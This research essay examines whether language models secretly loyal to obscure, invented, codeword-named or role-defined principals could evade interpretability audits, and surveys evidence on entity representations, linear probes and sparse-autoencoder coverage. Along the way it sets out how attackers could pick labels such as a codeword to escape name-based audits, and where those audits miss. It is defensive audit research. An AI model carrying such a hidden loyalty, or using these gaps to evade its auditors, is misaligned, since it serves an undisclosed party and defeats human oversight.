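# Whether an obscure or indirectly specified hidden principal could evade interpretability audits

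## Secret loyalties, hidden principals and the argument for evasion

A secret loyalty is a disposition to advance a particular party's interests that someone deliberately gives an AI model without disclosing it. That party is the model's principal. Researchers mostly discuss secret loyalties in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A developer first trains such a model to predict text from an enormous corpus, a stage called pretraining, and then trains it further to behave as an assistant. An attacker who tampers with either stage could produce a model that behaves normally for almost everyone but still advances the attacker's interests.

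The first of two such models has Emmanuel Macron, a head of state, as its principal. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained several models like this as a research exercise in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Their models favour a politician, and the online post of the same name identifies Macron as the principal in its sample replies. The second model is hypothetical, and its principal is a deputy director in a regional procurement office whose name occurs in a handful of pretraining documents or in none.

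A capable language model will encode a good deal about Macron because his name is common in ordinary text, so an auditor who can look inside the model loyal to him has somewhere to start. A model may encode almost nothing about the deputy director. Whether an auditor could still find a loyalty to the deputy director is an open question, and few experiments address it directly.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

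*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) counts a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Its examples of principals include an adversary nation-state and an executive at an AI company. If a developer openly writes a preference for some party into its model specification (the document that sets out how the model should behave), the loyalty is overt and the public can scrutinize it. In research on AI agents, "principal" usually means the party for whom an agent openly acts, so the word alone does not imply secrecy. *Loyal Agents* (2026), for example, uses it this way and is about training agents to keep that party's exploitable information from an opponent.

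A secret loyalty is, by definition, instilled deliberately, but training can also produce a loyalty by accident, for instance when a badly designed reward function rewards the model for favouring the chief executive. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that something like this may have happened when the Grok model looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. Because an accidental loyalty has no attacker, nobody has chosen its principal or label with the audit in mind.

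Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish secret loyalties from two cruder kinds of tampering. A model with a systematic ideological bias slants its answers consistently, which they think standard evaluations catch fairly easily. A model with a basic backdoor misbehaves in response to a trigger phrase, for example by producing insecure code. They reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for the attacker without needing a particular trigger. Kwon and colleagues' usage is broader and includes loyalties that have a trigger.

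A backdoor attacker specifies a behaviour, whereas an attacker who instils a secret loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the model to work out what serves it. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that the model must therefore represent, in some form, who the principal is and what the principal wants, and must judge whether the present situation offers a prudent opportunity to act. The essay on schemer motivations gives a related example. A model that cares about animal welfare for its own sake may happen to serve a principal who also cares about it, but the essay counts the model as loyal only if it promotes animal welfare *because* the principal's interests include it. A loyal model that reasons about whom it serves must therefore contain something that ties its behaviour to the principal, which an auditor would hope to find. A loyalty so narrow that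 it amounts to a reflex might need less internal structure.

### How broad a loyalty can be

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sets out. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty shows. A narrow loyalty shows only on a trigger that the attacker fixed in advance, while with a broad one the model continuously assesses the context for itself. Action breadth describes what the model then does, from one pre-specified action to whatever it judges will help.

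A loyalty's activation condition is the set of circumstances in which it shows in the model's behaviour. It can be a password, but in Lamerton and Roger's models it is evidence that the user holds extreme views which, if acted on, would help the politician. At the other extreme, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a model that needs no password and always pursues its hidden goal of advancing one person's interests and spreading the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is most concerned about loyalties at the broad end of either dimension.

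Breadth also affects what an auditor can expect to see. Kwon argues that a model must consider an opportunity to act before deciding against it, and that this deliberation may leave traces even when the output is harmless. If a password switches the loyalty on, an auditor without the password may find no such traces because the loyalty is dormant.

### Looking inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes an *activation*, a vector of numbers that is often several thousand long. When the text mentions Macron, the activations at and after his name form a pattern that later layers can use to retrieve facts such as his nationality and office. A pattern that encodes who or what a name refers to is called an *entity representation*.

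A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers commonly use to read activations. A linear probe takes an activation *h* and computes a score *w·h + b*, where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned from labelled examples. A high score means that the property the probe was trained to detect is probably present. According to Lamerton and Roger, MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple linear probes to detect "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to have a backdoor. It remains open whether the result carries over to models trained adversarially to deceive.

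The other tool, the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), needs no labels. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions *d₁, d₂, …* and rewrites each activation approximately as a sum

*h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …*

in which *c* is a constant vector and nearly all of the coefficients *aᵢ* are zero. Each direction in the dictionary is a *feature*. To label a feature, researchers look at the inputs on which its coefficient is large. If those inputs are all about French politics, they label it accordingly. The label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

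Auditors try to establish whether a model has a hidden flaw. Black-box auditors see only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box auditors also have its weights and activations. In an auditing game that Anthropic describes, four teams examined a model with a hidden objective, and the three with access to the model and its training data identified it. Some of their techniques used SAE features that were highly active on the incriminating training data. The objective involved exploiting biases in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training. Because it was not a loyalty to anyone, the game provides evidence about features as an auditing tool but didn't test whether an obscure principal could evade an audit.

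Models such as the one in that game are *model organisms*, which researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so they can test detection methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Because the experimenters know which models are loyal, they can compute an audit's *recall*, the share of loyal models that it flags. They also need something to compare a suspect model with. A *matched control* is a model or prompt that differs from the suspect one only in the thing under test. A *reference model* is an earlier or separately trained version of the suspect model, and it may differ in other ways too.

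The argument for evasion mainly concerns the *name-based audit*, in which the auditor searches for a loyalty through the model's representations of named candidates. The essay on schemer motivations sketches a version in which the auditor trains probes for concepts such as "authority" or "deference", presents the model with descriptions of a candidate, and checks whether the probes respond more strongly than they do to descriptions of other people. The essay warns that its suggested techniques might not work without modification, since a competent attacker would have trained against them.

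This design requires a list of candidates. Kwon thinks such a list is feasible because only a limited number of actors could plausibly benefit from an attack. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider with access to training infrastructure. The deputy director from the procurement office is on neither list. Many of the engineers on the longer list also probably appear very little in the public text that models learn from, so even when an auditor tests the right name, it may evoke almost nothing in the model.

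### Four kinds of hard principal

An *obscure principal* is a real party who appears rarely or never in the model's pretraining text. The deputy director is one, and so, probably, is the lab employee in another of that essay's examples, who tampers with training data to make a model loyal to themselves. Obscurity comes with the person the attacker serves and is not a technique the attacker chooses. But loyalty to a near-unknown would be stronger evidence of tampering if anybody found it, because, according to the essay, a loyalty is less incriminating the more salient its principal is in the training data.

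A *fictional principal* is an invented party. It is of little use to a real attacker but useful to experimenters, because a model has no prior knowledge of it. *LoyalLens*, a July 2026 hackathon project by 2vane that has not been peer reviewed, uses fictional principals, including one named "veltara", and runs a linear probe on the activations of a loyal model and a matched control. Fictional principals are an imperfect substitute for obscure ones, because a real deputy director has an employer and perhaps some namesakes, and the model may already have learned something from a few mentions in its pretraining text.

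A *codeword principal* is a party, possibly a famous one, that the model has learned to refer to by an arbitrary word instead of the usual name. Suppose the attacker's training text uses "Larkspur" wherever it means a well-known finance minister. The model may encode a great deal under the minister's real name while the loyalty is tied to "Larkspur", a word that no auditor has a reason to try. Here the attacker can choose the label, and could do so with a particular audit in mind.

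A codeword such as "Larkspur" names the beneficiary, whereas a trigger is a string that switches the behaviour on and may have no connection with the beneficiary's identity. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that starts to insert vulnerabilities when it meets a passphrase, such as a unique variable name, that insiders have planted in a target company's files. The essay on schemer motivations describes a password that serves as evidence that the model is talking to its principal. In either case, the model may represent the principal under an ordinary name. An auditor looking for a trigger has to find an input that changes what the model does, while an auditor faced with a codeword name has to find out whom it refers to. A single string could be both a name and a trigger, so the two are easy to confuse.

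A *role-defined principal* is whoever fits a description, such as the holder of an office. The same essay lists "POTUS", the US president, as a possible principal alongside Vladimir Putin, an individual. A model loyal to Putin himself would stay loyal to him if he left office, while a model loyal to the US president would switch to the new one at the inauguration, even if the pretraining text never mentioned that person. Such a model could have a rich representation of the office without having any representation of its current occupant.

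These kinds can overlap. An attacker could refer by codeword to whoever holds the deputy director's post.

### The argument for evasion

The case that such principals would escape an interpretability audit rests on four premises:

1. A name-based audit needs an entity representation of the principal that is strong and reachable.
2. Obscure, fictional, codeword and role-defined principals lack one.
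3. Training the loyalty does not create a substitute that the audit would catch.
4. No other internal sign gives the loyalty away.

"Strong" and "reachable" are separate requirements. A representation is strong if the name evokes a consistent pattern that a probe or an SAE feature can distinguish from the patterns for other names. It is reachable if the inputs the auditor tries will evoke it. The deputy director may fail on strength, though how much strength depends on a name's frequency would have to be measured. The finance minister fails on reachability, because the auditor types her name and the loyalty is tied to another word. If the principal is a role, the auditor's list of people may never lead to the office.

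The third premise is in tension with Kwon's claim that a loyal model must represent who its principal is. If pretraining gave the model no knowledge of the principal, the training that installs the loyalty presumably has to provide some, and this could create a new entity representation. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that the new representation is too weak for the auditor's tools to detect, or is attached to a label the auditor will not try.

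The fourth premise is the broadest because it covers every internal sign that does not depend on the principal's name. Kwon's traces of deliberation would be one such sign. Another might be a general mark left by the training itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that further training on a narrow domain creates strong biases in a model's activations, from which an investigator can work out the domain. Whether a loyalty to an obscure principal leaves such a mark is a separate question.

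If the first three premises are true, name-based audits would miss the loyalty, but a different kind of audit might still find it. The conclusion about interpretability audits in general also depends on the fourth premise. Each premise is an empirical claim that could hold for one kind of principal and fail for another, and the following sections test them against the evidence.

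## How often a name appears in training text and how strongly a model represents it

The first two premises of the argument for evasion assume a link between how often a party's name occurs in pretraining text and how strongly a model represents that party. The link is real, and researchers have quantified it for some measures of strength. But those measurements concern facts and SAE features, and an auditor may need less than either.

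### How a name becomes one representation

A model usually receives a personal name as several tokens and reads them in order. When it processes "Michael" in "Michael Jordan", it cannot use the surname, because attention, the mechanism that copies information between positions, reaches only backwards. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced what happens once the name is complete in Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. In the early layers, attention heads, the separate units that do the copying, merge the parts of the name into the activation at its last token. Heads in later layers then extract facts from that activation and move them to the position where the model is about to answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads promotes the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", and for the German town of Detmold it promotes "Westfalen".

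Their evidence comes from activation patching. They ran the model on a question about an entity it had learned about, stored the activation at one token and layer, and inserted it into a run on a question about an entity it hadn't learned about. If the output moved towards the first entity's answer, the inserted activation carried the information needed for that answer. The pattern held across entity types and in two model sizes, and it explains why researchers usually read an entity's representation at the last token of its name.

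Researchers can mean several things when they call a model's representation of an entity strong. They may mean that the model recalls facts about the entity when asked, that a simple linear map can recover those facts from the activation, that an SAE has a feature that responds specifically to the entity, or that adding the relevant direction to the activations (steering) changes the model's behaviour predictably. All of these tend to hold for Macron. For a rarer name, some can hold without the others. A name-based audit may not need any of them, because it relies on the weaker condition that activations differ consistently between this name and others.

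### How unequal the counts are

Names in ordinary text follow Zipf's law, under which a few are extremely common and the great majority are rare. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2, a family of models with fully public training data. "China" appears 441 million times, while "Luxembourg", still a famous name, appears 6.8 million times. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces mentions of entities through a model's training data, groups Wikipedia's entities by how many hyperlinks point to them, and 99.7% of them fall outside the most-linked group. The deputy director presumably has no Wikipedia page.

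Even the counts are uncertain, because a search for an exact string can pick up namesakes and misses other forms of a name. Chan and colleagues therefore added up variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". For moderately known entities, *LMEnt* found at least 20 more correct passages than string search in 40% of cases. For the rarest entities it found only a few more, but these have so few mentions that a few passages matter. An auditor who searches the corpus for the deputy director's full name may therefore wrongly conclude that the model was never trained on text about her.

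Chan and colleagues have causal evidence that the frequency of a name in training text affects what a model learns. They trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch and repeatedly asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France is mentioned about three times as often as Brazil in the corpus, so a model that goes by familiarity will wrongly choose France. Early in training, the models tended to choose the more frequent name. Later they tended to choose by position in the question, and they learned to compare the actual areas only if the training mix contained enough added examples of the task. When the researchers altered the natural text so that countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker, and it nearly vanished when the added examples were evenly distributed too. Under the natural distribution,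 the preference shrank during training but never disappeared, and accuracy stayed higher on questions whose correct answer was the more frequent name. The same phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, though some tasks and model sizes skipped a phase.

These results concern models' answers, not their activations, and every country is common compared with a procurement official. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) covers lower frequencies. It tests small models on the grammar and meaning of rare words, and their scores fall sharply as the words become rarer. However, increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words improved the handling of rare words without any increase in model size.

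Training a model on ten times as much text of the same kind gives a rare name ten times as many mentions but leaves its share of the corpus unchanged. How well a model learns facts associated with a name seems to depend at least partly on the number of mentions, whereas the chance that an SAE has a feature for the name seems to depend on its share.

### Recovering facts with a linear map

Consider the relation "capital of", with France as the subject and Paris as the object. Let *s* be the activation at the last token of "France" in a middle layer, and let *o* be the activation from which the model produces "Paris". Many layers of nonlinear computation lie between the two. For some relations, though, a single linear map does almost the same job:

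*o ≈ W·s + b*

The matrix *W* and the vector *b* depend only on the relation, so the map that takes France to Paris should also take Japan to Tokyo. Researchers estimate *W* and *b* by measuring how small changes in *s* change *o* for a few example subjects and averaging the results.

They score such a map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map gives the same answer as the full model. Causality tests the map in reverse. Suppose a researcher wants the model to answer "Rome" when the question is about France. The map implies that the activation for France should change by

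*Δs = W⁺·(o_Rome − o_Paris)*

where *W⁺* is an approximate inverse of *W*. The researcher adds *Δs* to the activation and checks the answer. The causality score is the share of such edits that succeed, and a high score is evidence that the model's own computation depends on the direction the map has found.

The quality of these linear maps correlates closely with pretraining counts, particularly how often the subject and object occur together. The average causality score passes 0.9 at about 1,100 co-occurrences in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, about 2,000 in OLMo-7B, and about 4,400 in the smaller OLMo-1B. The correlation holds at every stage of pretraining. The quality of the maps also helps to predict how often terms occurred in the corpus, so an auditor who cannot see the pretraining data might use it to estimate how obscure a candidate is to the model.

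The deputy director appears in only a handful of documents, and she would have to appear alongside her employer at least a thousand times to reach even the lowest of these thresholds. This doesn't settle whether the model represents her, because linear maps form *consistently* above the thresholds and sometimes form below them. The score also describes a whole relation, not a single person. An auditor who has estimated the map for "works for" from well-documented people can apply it to the activation for a name that occurs five times, and a low average score for rare subjects would not determine the result for her name. If the map fails, that shows only that her employer cannot be read from her name in this way. Her name could still produce a distinctive pattern that is useless for recalling facts.

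### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked beyond knowledge of particular people and tested whether the activation at a name encodes that the model can recall facts about the entity at all. They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and prompted each model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

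They then ran existing SAEs on the activation at the last token of each name. They scored each feature by the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown entities on which it was active, so a feature active on all known entities and no unknown ones would score 1. They removed features that fired often on random text and, to find one that worked for every type of entity, ranked the rest by their lowest score across the four types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers.

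The researchers found a pair of features in each model, one for known entities and one for unknown entities. In the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the unknown-entity feature is active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men*. The nine-billion-parameter version and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, have similar features.

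Steering showed that the features have effects as well as correlations. The method adds a multiple of a feature's direction *d* to the activation *x*:

*x_new = x + α·d*

When asked 100 questions about unknown entities, the smaller Gemma model sometimes declined to answer and sometimes made something up. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction, the model declined almost every time, and it could even decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction, refusals dropped sharply. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The researchers used random directions as a control.

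The directions also change how the model looks up facts. The attention heads that extract attributes attend more to a name the model knows, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduces that attention. Recall for an obscure name may therefore be poor not only because the model has stored few facts about it, but also because the model retrieves less of what it has stored.

The evidence is weaker in the other models. Adding the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals in Llama. In the larger Gemma model, the top unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-ranked feature did so in nine. The steering vector was also about twice as long as the activation it was added to, so the experiments show what the direction can do under strong steering but don't measure its effect in normal use.

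These models date from 2024 and are small by present standards. The definition of "known" is also narrow. A model that has learned from a few sentences that the deputy director works in procurement could still get every question about her birthplace and birth date wrong. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may misclassify some entities in this way.

### Unfamiliarity as a signal

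If a model encodes that a name is unfamiliar, then an obscure principal's name is not internally silent. It evokes at least the unknown-entity feature. Ferrando and colleagues checked their features on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Unknown-entity feature active | Known-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
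| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity feature misses between a quarter and almost half of the titles. Some titles may have occurred in the training data by coincidence, since songs often reuse common phrases. The features do not seem to respond merely to improbable strings of tokens, which rare names tend to be. On general web text, the researchers found almost no correlation between each feature's activation and the probability of the token (at most 0.067).

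The internal signal is useful because the model's answers are a poor guide to what it knows. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models frequently respond to questions about rare topics with fluent false statements instead of expressing uncertainty. When asked about Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, the smaller Gemma model answered that he was born in Berlin. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. An auditor will therefore learn little by asking a suspect model whether it has heard of the deputy director.

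A broader measure of unfamiliarity counts how many SAE features an input activates. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model on simple stories that contained no spelling mistakes, then added mistakes to its input. When every word had one, the model's activations used nearly 30% more features. They combined two signs of strangeness into a single score,

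*F(x) = (reconstruction error)/s + Σ zᵢ·log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)*

where *s* is the typical reconstruction error, *zᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, and *pᵢ* is how often that feature was active in training. The first term is large if the SAE cannot rebuild the activation well, and the second is large if unusual features are active. The count of active features also rose with spelling mistakes in Llama 3.1 8B. But Suresh and colleagues studied corrupted text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), and a rare name in an otherwise ordinary sentence is a much smaller disturbance. Whether the score would register it is unknown.

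Almost every name in the world is unfamiliar to a model, so even if a perfect detector of unfamiliar names flagged the deputy director, an auditor would learn nothing about whether the model serves her. The signal has two more modest uses. It can help an auditor decide which clean results to distrust, because a search through entity representations that finds nothing is weak evidence if the model barely recognizes the name. An auditor can also look for the reverse case, a name that the model treats as familiar although nothing in the pretraining text explains why. That could happen if the training that installed the loyalty also taught the model about its principal.

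### How rare a concept can be and still have an SAE feature

An auditor who relies on an SAE depends on which features its dictionary contains. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured this on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs on one of its middle layers, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. In the largest, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million alive.

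"Scaling Monosemanticity" found features for famous people, including Margaret Thatcher, Albert Einstein and Amelia Earhart. To measure coverage, the researchers gave the model a phrase naming a concept, took the five most active features at the last token, and had a model describe what each one responded to. A human then judged whether the concept was the most important part of any description. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. An auditor using that SAE would therefore find no feature for some places the model knew about.

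Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on its frequency. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each SAE they found the frequency at which a concept was as likely as not to have a feature. In every case this was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. As a rule of thumb,

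*number of live features needed ≈ 1 / frequency of the concept*

for an even chance of finding a feature for it.

We can apply the rule to three names. The first occurs once in ten million tokens, and the second once in a billion. The third is the deputy director's, which we assume occurs five times in a corpus of a trillion tokens.

| Frequency of the name | Mentions in a trillion tokens | Live features for an even chance | Relative to the 12 million in the largest SAE |
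|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten million tokens | 100,000 | 10 million | 0.8 times |
| Once in a billion tokens | 1,000 | 1 billion | about 80 times |
| Five times in a trillion tokens | 5 | 200 billion | about 17,000 times |

The largest SAE would have slightly better than even odds of including the first name. If 65% of features are dead, an SAE needs about 29 million in total to have 10 million live ones. The second name needs a far larger SAE. Each feature requires one vector to detect it and another to write it back, so a billion features take about 8 trillion parameters for a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, such as Llama 3.1 8B. That is about a thousand times as many parameters as the model has, before allowing for dead features.

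The amount of SAE training text is a further obstacle. Templeton and colleagues suggest that an SAE may have to encounter a concept some fixed number of times to learn a feature for it. If that number were 100, the SAE would need a billion tokens to learn a feature for the first name, 100 billion for the second, and 20 trillion for the deputy director's, which is twenty times the whole corpus in this example.

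A name that occurs once in a billion tokens is not especially obscure, since it appears 1,000 times in the trillion-token corpus. That is close to the number of co-occurrences at which linear maps become reliable in GPT-J. The comparison is rough because it mixes models and because not every mention of a person states the fact in question. Still, it suggests that models can recall facts about a range of moderately known people for whom no practical SAE has a dedicated feature. Larger pretraining corpora would widen that range, because these people would get more mentions while their share of the text, which determines the dictionary size needed to give them a feature, stayed the same.

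The bottom row of the table is at best a rough estimate. The rule comes from dictionaries of up to 12 million live features, so the last row extrapolates by a factor of more than ten thousand. The rule also comes from single words, whereas a person's name usually has several tokens, each with its own associations. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether coverage depends on frequency in the model's pretraining text or in the text used to train the SAE, because the two were very similar. If it depends on the SAE's training text, an auditor with a list of candidates could add many passages about them and train a dictionary that covers them. If it depends on what the model learned in pretraining, the extra passages would help less.

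The features an SAE learns can vary between training runs. *Position* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should prioritize features that recur across runs. It reports a consistency score of about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, for a suitable type of SAE on a language model's activations. Consistency depended on how frequent a feature was. Suresh and colleagues note that separately trained SAEs learn different individual features, though together the features span much the same space. So if an auditor finds no feature for a rare name in one SAE, another SAE might still have one.

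Finding a feature can also mislead an auditor. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly, and argues that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A feature that seems to represent a minor official could likewise respond mainly to procurement or to officials in general. An auditor would have to check the feature's weaker activations before concluding that it represents that official.

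### Representation without a dedicated feature

A model may encode information about a person even if it has no feature for that person. Templeton and colleagues explain that a model can specify a concept by combining features for broader ones. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The deputy director could similarly be represented by a combination of features for public officials, a region, procurement and whatever her surname suggests. An auditor might then find a recognizable pattern by comparing whole activations, even though a search of the feature labels for her name would find nothing.

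The SAE may also drop information. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so their reconstructions missed up to 35%. The missing part could plausibly include rare concepts, though nobody has shown that it includes an obscure person's identity. A linear probe avoids this problem because it works on the original activations. An auditor can train one to distinguish the deputy director's name from the names of comparable officials, using many sentences that contain each.

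Such a probe would probably succeed simply because different names consist of different tokens, and the model has to encode which tokens it has read to repeat them correctly. A direction that separates one name from another may well exist even for a name that never appeared in the model's training text. That direction would only represent the name's spelling, which is not evidence of loyalty by itself. To be useful for an audit, the direction has to connect to the part of the model's computation that favours the principal. Facts about the principal provide one such connection, and the installed loyalty may provide another.

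### What this means for the first two premises

Premise 1, that a name-based audit needs a strong and reachable representation, is close to true for an auditor who looks up feature labels. The London boroughs show that this lookup can fail even when the model has ample knowledge. Premise 1 is less clearly true for an auditor who uses probes or compares activations directly, since those methods need only a consistent difference between names. The required size of that difference depends on the audit's design.

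The evidence for premise 2, that the hard kinds of principal lack a strong representation, is strongest for obscure people. Reliable linear maps require thousands of co-occurrences, and dedicated SAE features require many more mentions than the deputy director has. The same reasoning applies more strongly to fictional principals, who are never mentioned in pretraining text, although an invented name may carry associations from words that resemble it.

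Name frequency does not give the same support for principals specified by a codeword or a description. The finance minister known as "Larkspur" is hard for an audit to identify, but counting how often her name appears does not measure that difficulty. "Larkspur" is also the ordinary name of a flower and has its own representation in the model, and "US president" is a common phrase in training text.

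The evidence indicates that models have less factual knowledge of rarely mentioned people and are less likely to have features dedicated to them, but a usable direction for such a person could still exist. Ferrando and colleagues separated known names from unknown ones, and Templeton and colleagues looked for features that matched concepts. Neither group tested whether a probe could distinguish one rarely mentioned person from another in a way that relates to how the model treats them. An experiment on premise 2 would have to test this using names of graded frequency, from thousands of mentions in the training text down to none.

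## How an audit built on well-known names works and where it can miss

In a name-based audit, the auditor scores each candidate principal by how much special status the model seems to attach to its name, and flags the model if any score is unusually high. The essay on schemer motivations sketches the central comparison between names. A working audit also needs a list of names, a set of prompts and a threshold, and a weakly represented principal could escape detection through a gap in any of them.

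### From a list of names to a flagged model

The auditor starts with a list of candidates. If the deputy director is not on it, the audit can find her only by accident, for example if loyalty to her also raises the score of a listed minister whom the model associates with her office. The auditor could add every official in the country, but each extra name adds another chance of a false alarm.

Next, the auditor collects activations. The auditor writes template sentences, such as a request to prepare a briefing for a certain person, and inserts each candidate's name in turn. The auditor does the same with comparison names, ideally those of people with similar jobs and nationalities, then runs the suspect model on every sentence. The auditor stores the activations at the last token of the name and at the position just before the model's answer.

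These prompts may never evoke the principal. They miss a loyalty tied to "Larkspur", and a neutral request for a briefing may not meet a narrow activation condition even if it uses the right name. For the deputy director, the auditor may want to add her job title to give the model more context. The activations will then partly encode the title, so the comparison names need the same title.

To turn activations into scores, the auditor can train a probe for a concept such as deference, using passages in which an assistant defers to somebody and passages in which it does not. If *hₜ(n)* is the activation for name *n* in template *t*, and there are *T* templates, the candidate's score is the average output of the probe:

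*s(n) = (1/T)·Σₜ (w·hₜ(n) + b)*

The direction *w* may be a poor guide to obscure people. If most of the training passages are about presidents and chief executives, *w* will partly measure fame or high office, which the deputy director lacks. The auditor could instead estimate a direction for her alone by averaging the activations from *m* passages that mention her and subtracting the average for other officials. If each of the *d* numbers in an activation varies independently between passages with standard deviation *σ*, the error in her average has a length of about

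*σ·√(d/m)*

With 4,096 numbers per activation, the error is 16*σ* for 16 passages and 2*σ* for 1,024. A famous name might differ from others by enough to be detected despite the larger error, while a faint difference would need many more passages. The auditor can fix a shortage of text by writing more sentences about the deputy director. Examples of a model being *loyal* to someone like her are much harder to obtain, because somebody has to train each loyal model.

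An auditor with an SAE can instead search its feature labels, or list the features that are more active on a candidate's name than on the comparison names. Rare names mostly have no feature of their own, and any that exists may be mislabeled. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, but its automatically generated label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. An auditor who searched the labels for "Italy" would have missed it, even though Italy is well known.

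Finally, the auditor measures how much scores vary in clean models, which have no loyalty, and sets a threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. Testing model organisms with planted loyalties then shows how many loyal models exceed the threshold. The auditor will probably also use these model organisms to choose the layer, the templates and the type of probe. If every planted principal is famous, all of these choices will suit famous principals. The auditor then scans the suspect model and investigates any name that scores above the threshold.

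### Probes with little or unrepresentative data

SAE features might be well suited to rare principals because a probe on them should need fewer examples than a probe on raw activations. It can use a dictionary of ready-made concepts instead of having to learn thousands of weights. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using activations mainly from Gemma 2 9B. Several tasks were about people, such as whether a historical figure was a politician.

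For each SAE probe, they ranked features by how much their average activation differed between the "yes" and "no" examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. They measured quality by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

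In their main comparison, the researchers tested what SAE probes add to the other methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them, and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of training examples, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average advantage when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, SAE probes did not beat ordinary logistic regression.

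An audit for obscure principals would also apply a probe to names unlike those in the probe's training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight shifts of this general type. In three, they trained the probe on historical figures and tested it on altered spellings of names or on cartoon characters. Across the eight tasks, SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase. A feature for a principal could be tied just as closely to one way of naming them.

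The researchers also tried removing features that another model judged irrelevant. This improved the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the shifted tasks but failed on the one about politicians, where all eight features in the probe seemed necessary.

Some evidence favors SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE probes that combined information from many tokens beat ordinary single-token probes on safety-related tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues let their own SAE probes use every token, the share of tasks where those probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also use every token. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

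For an auditor who already has a list of names and some labelled examples, the results from Kantamneni and colleagues favour a plain linear probe over an SAE. An SAE is more attractive when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Probing is also only one use for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues do not conclude that they are useless. None of the 113 tasks compared common names with rare ones or involved a loyal model, so we still don't know how much harder obscure names are to detect.

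### A toy calculation

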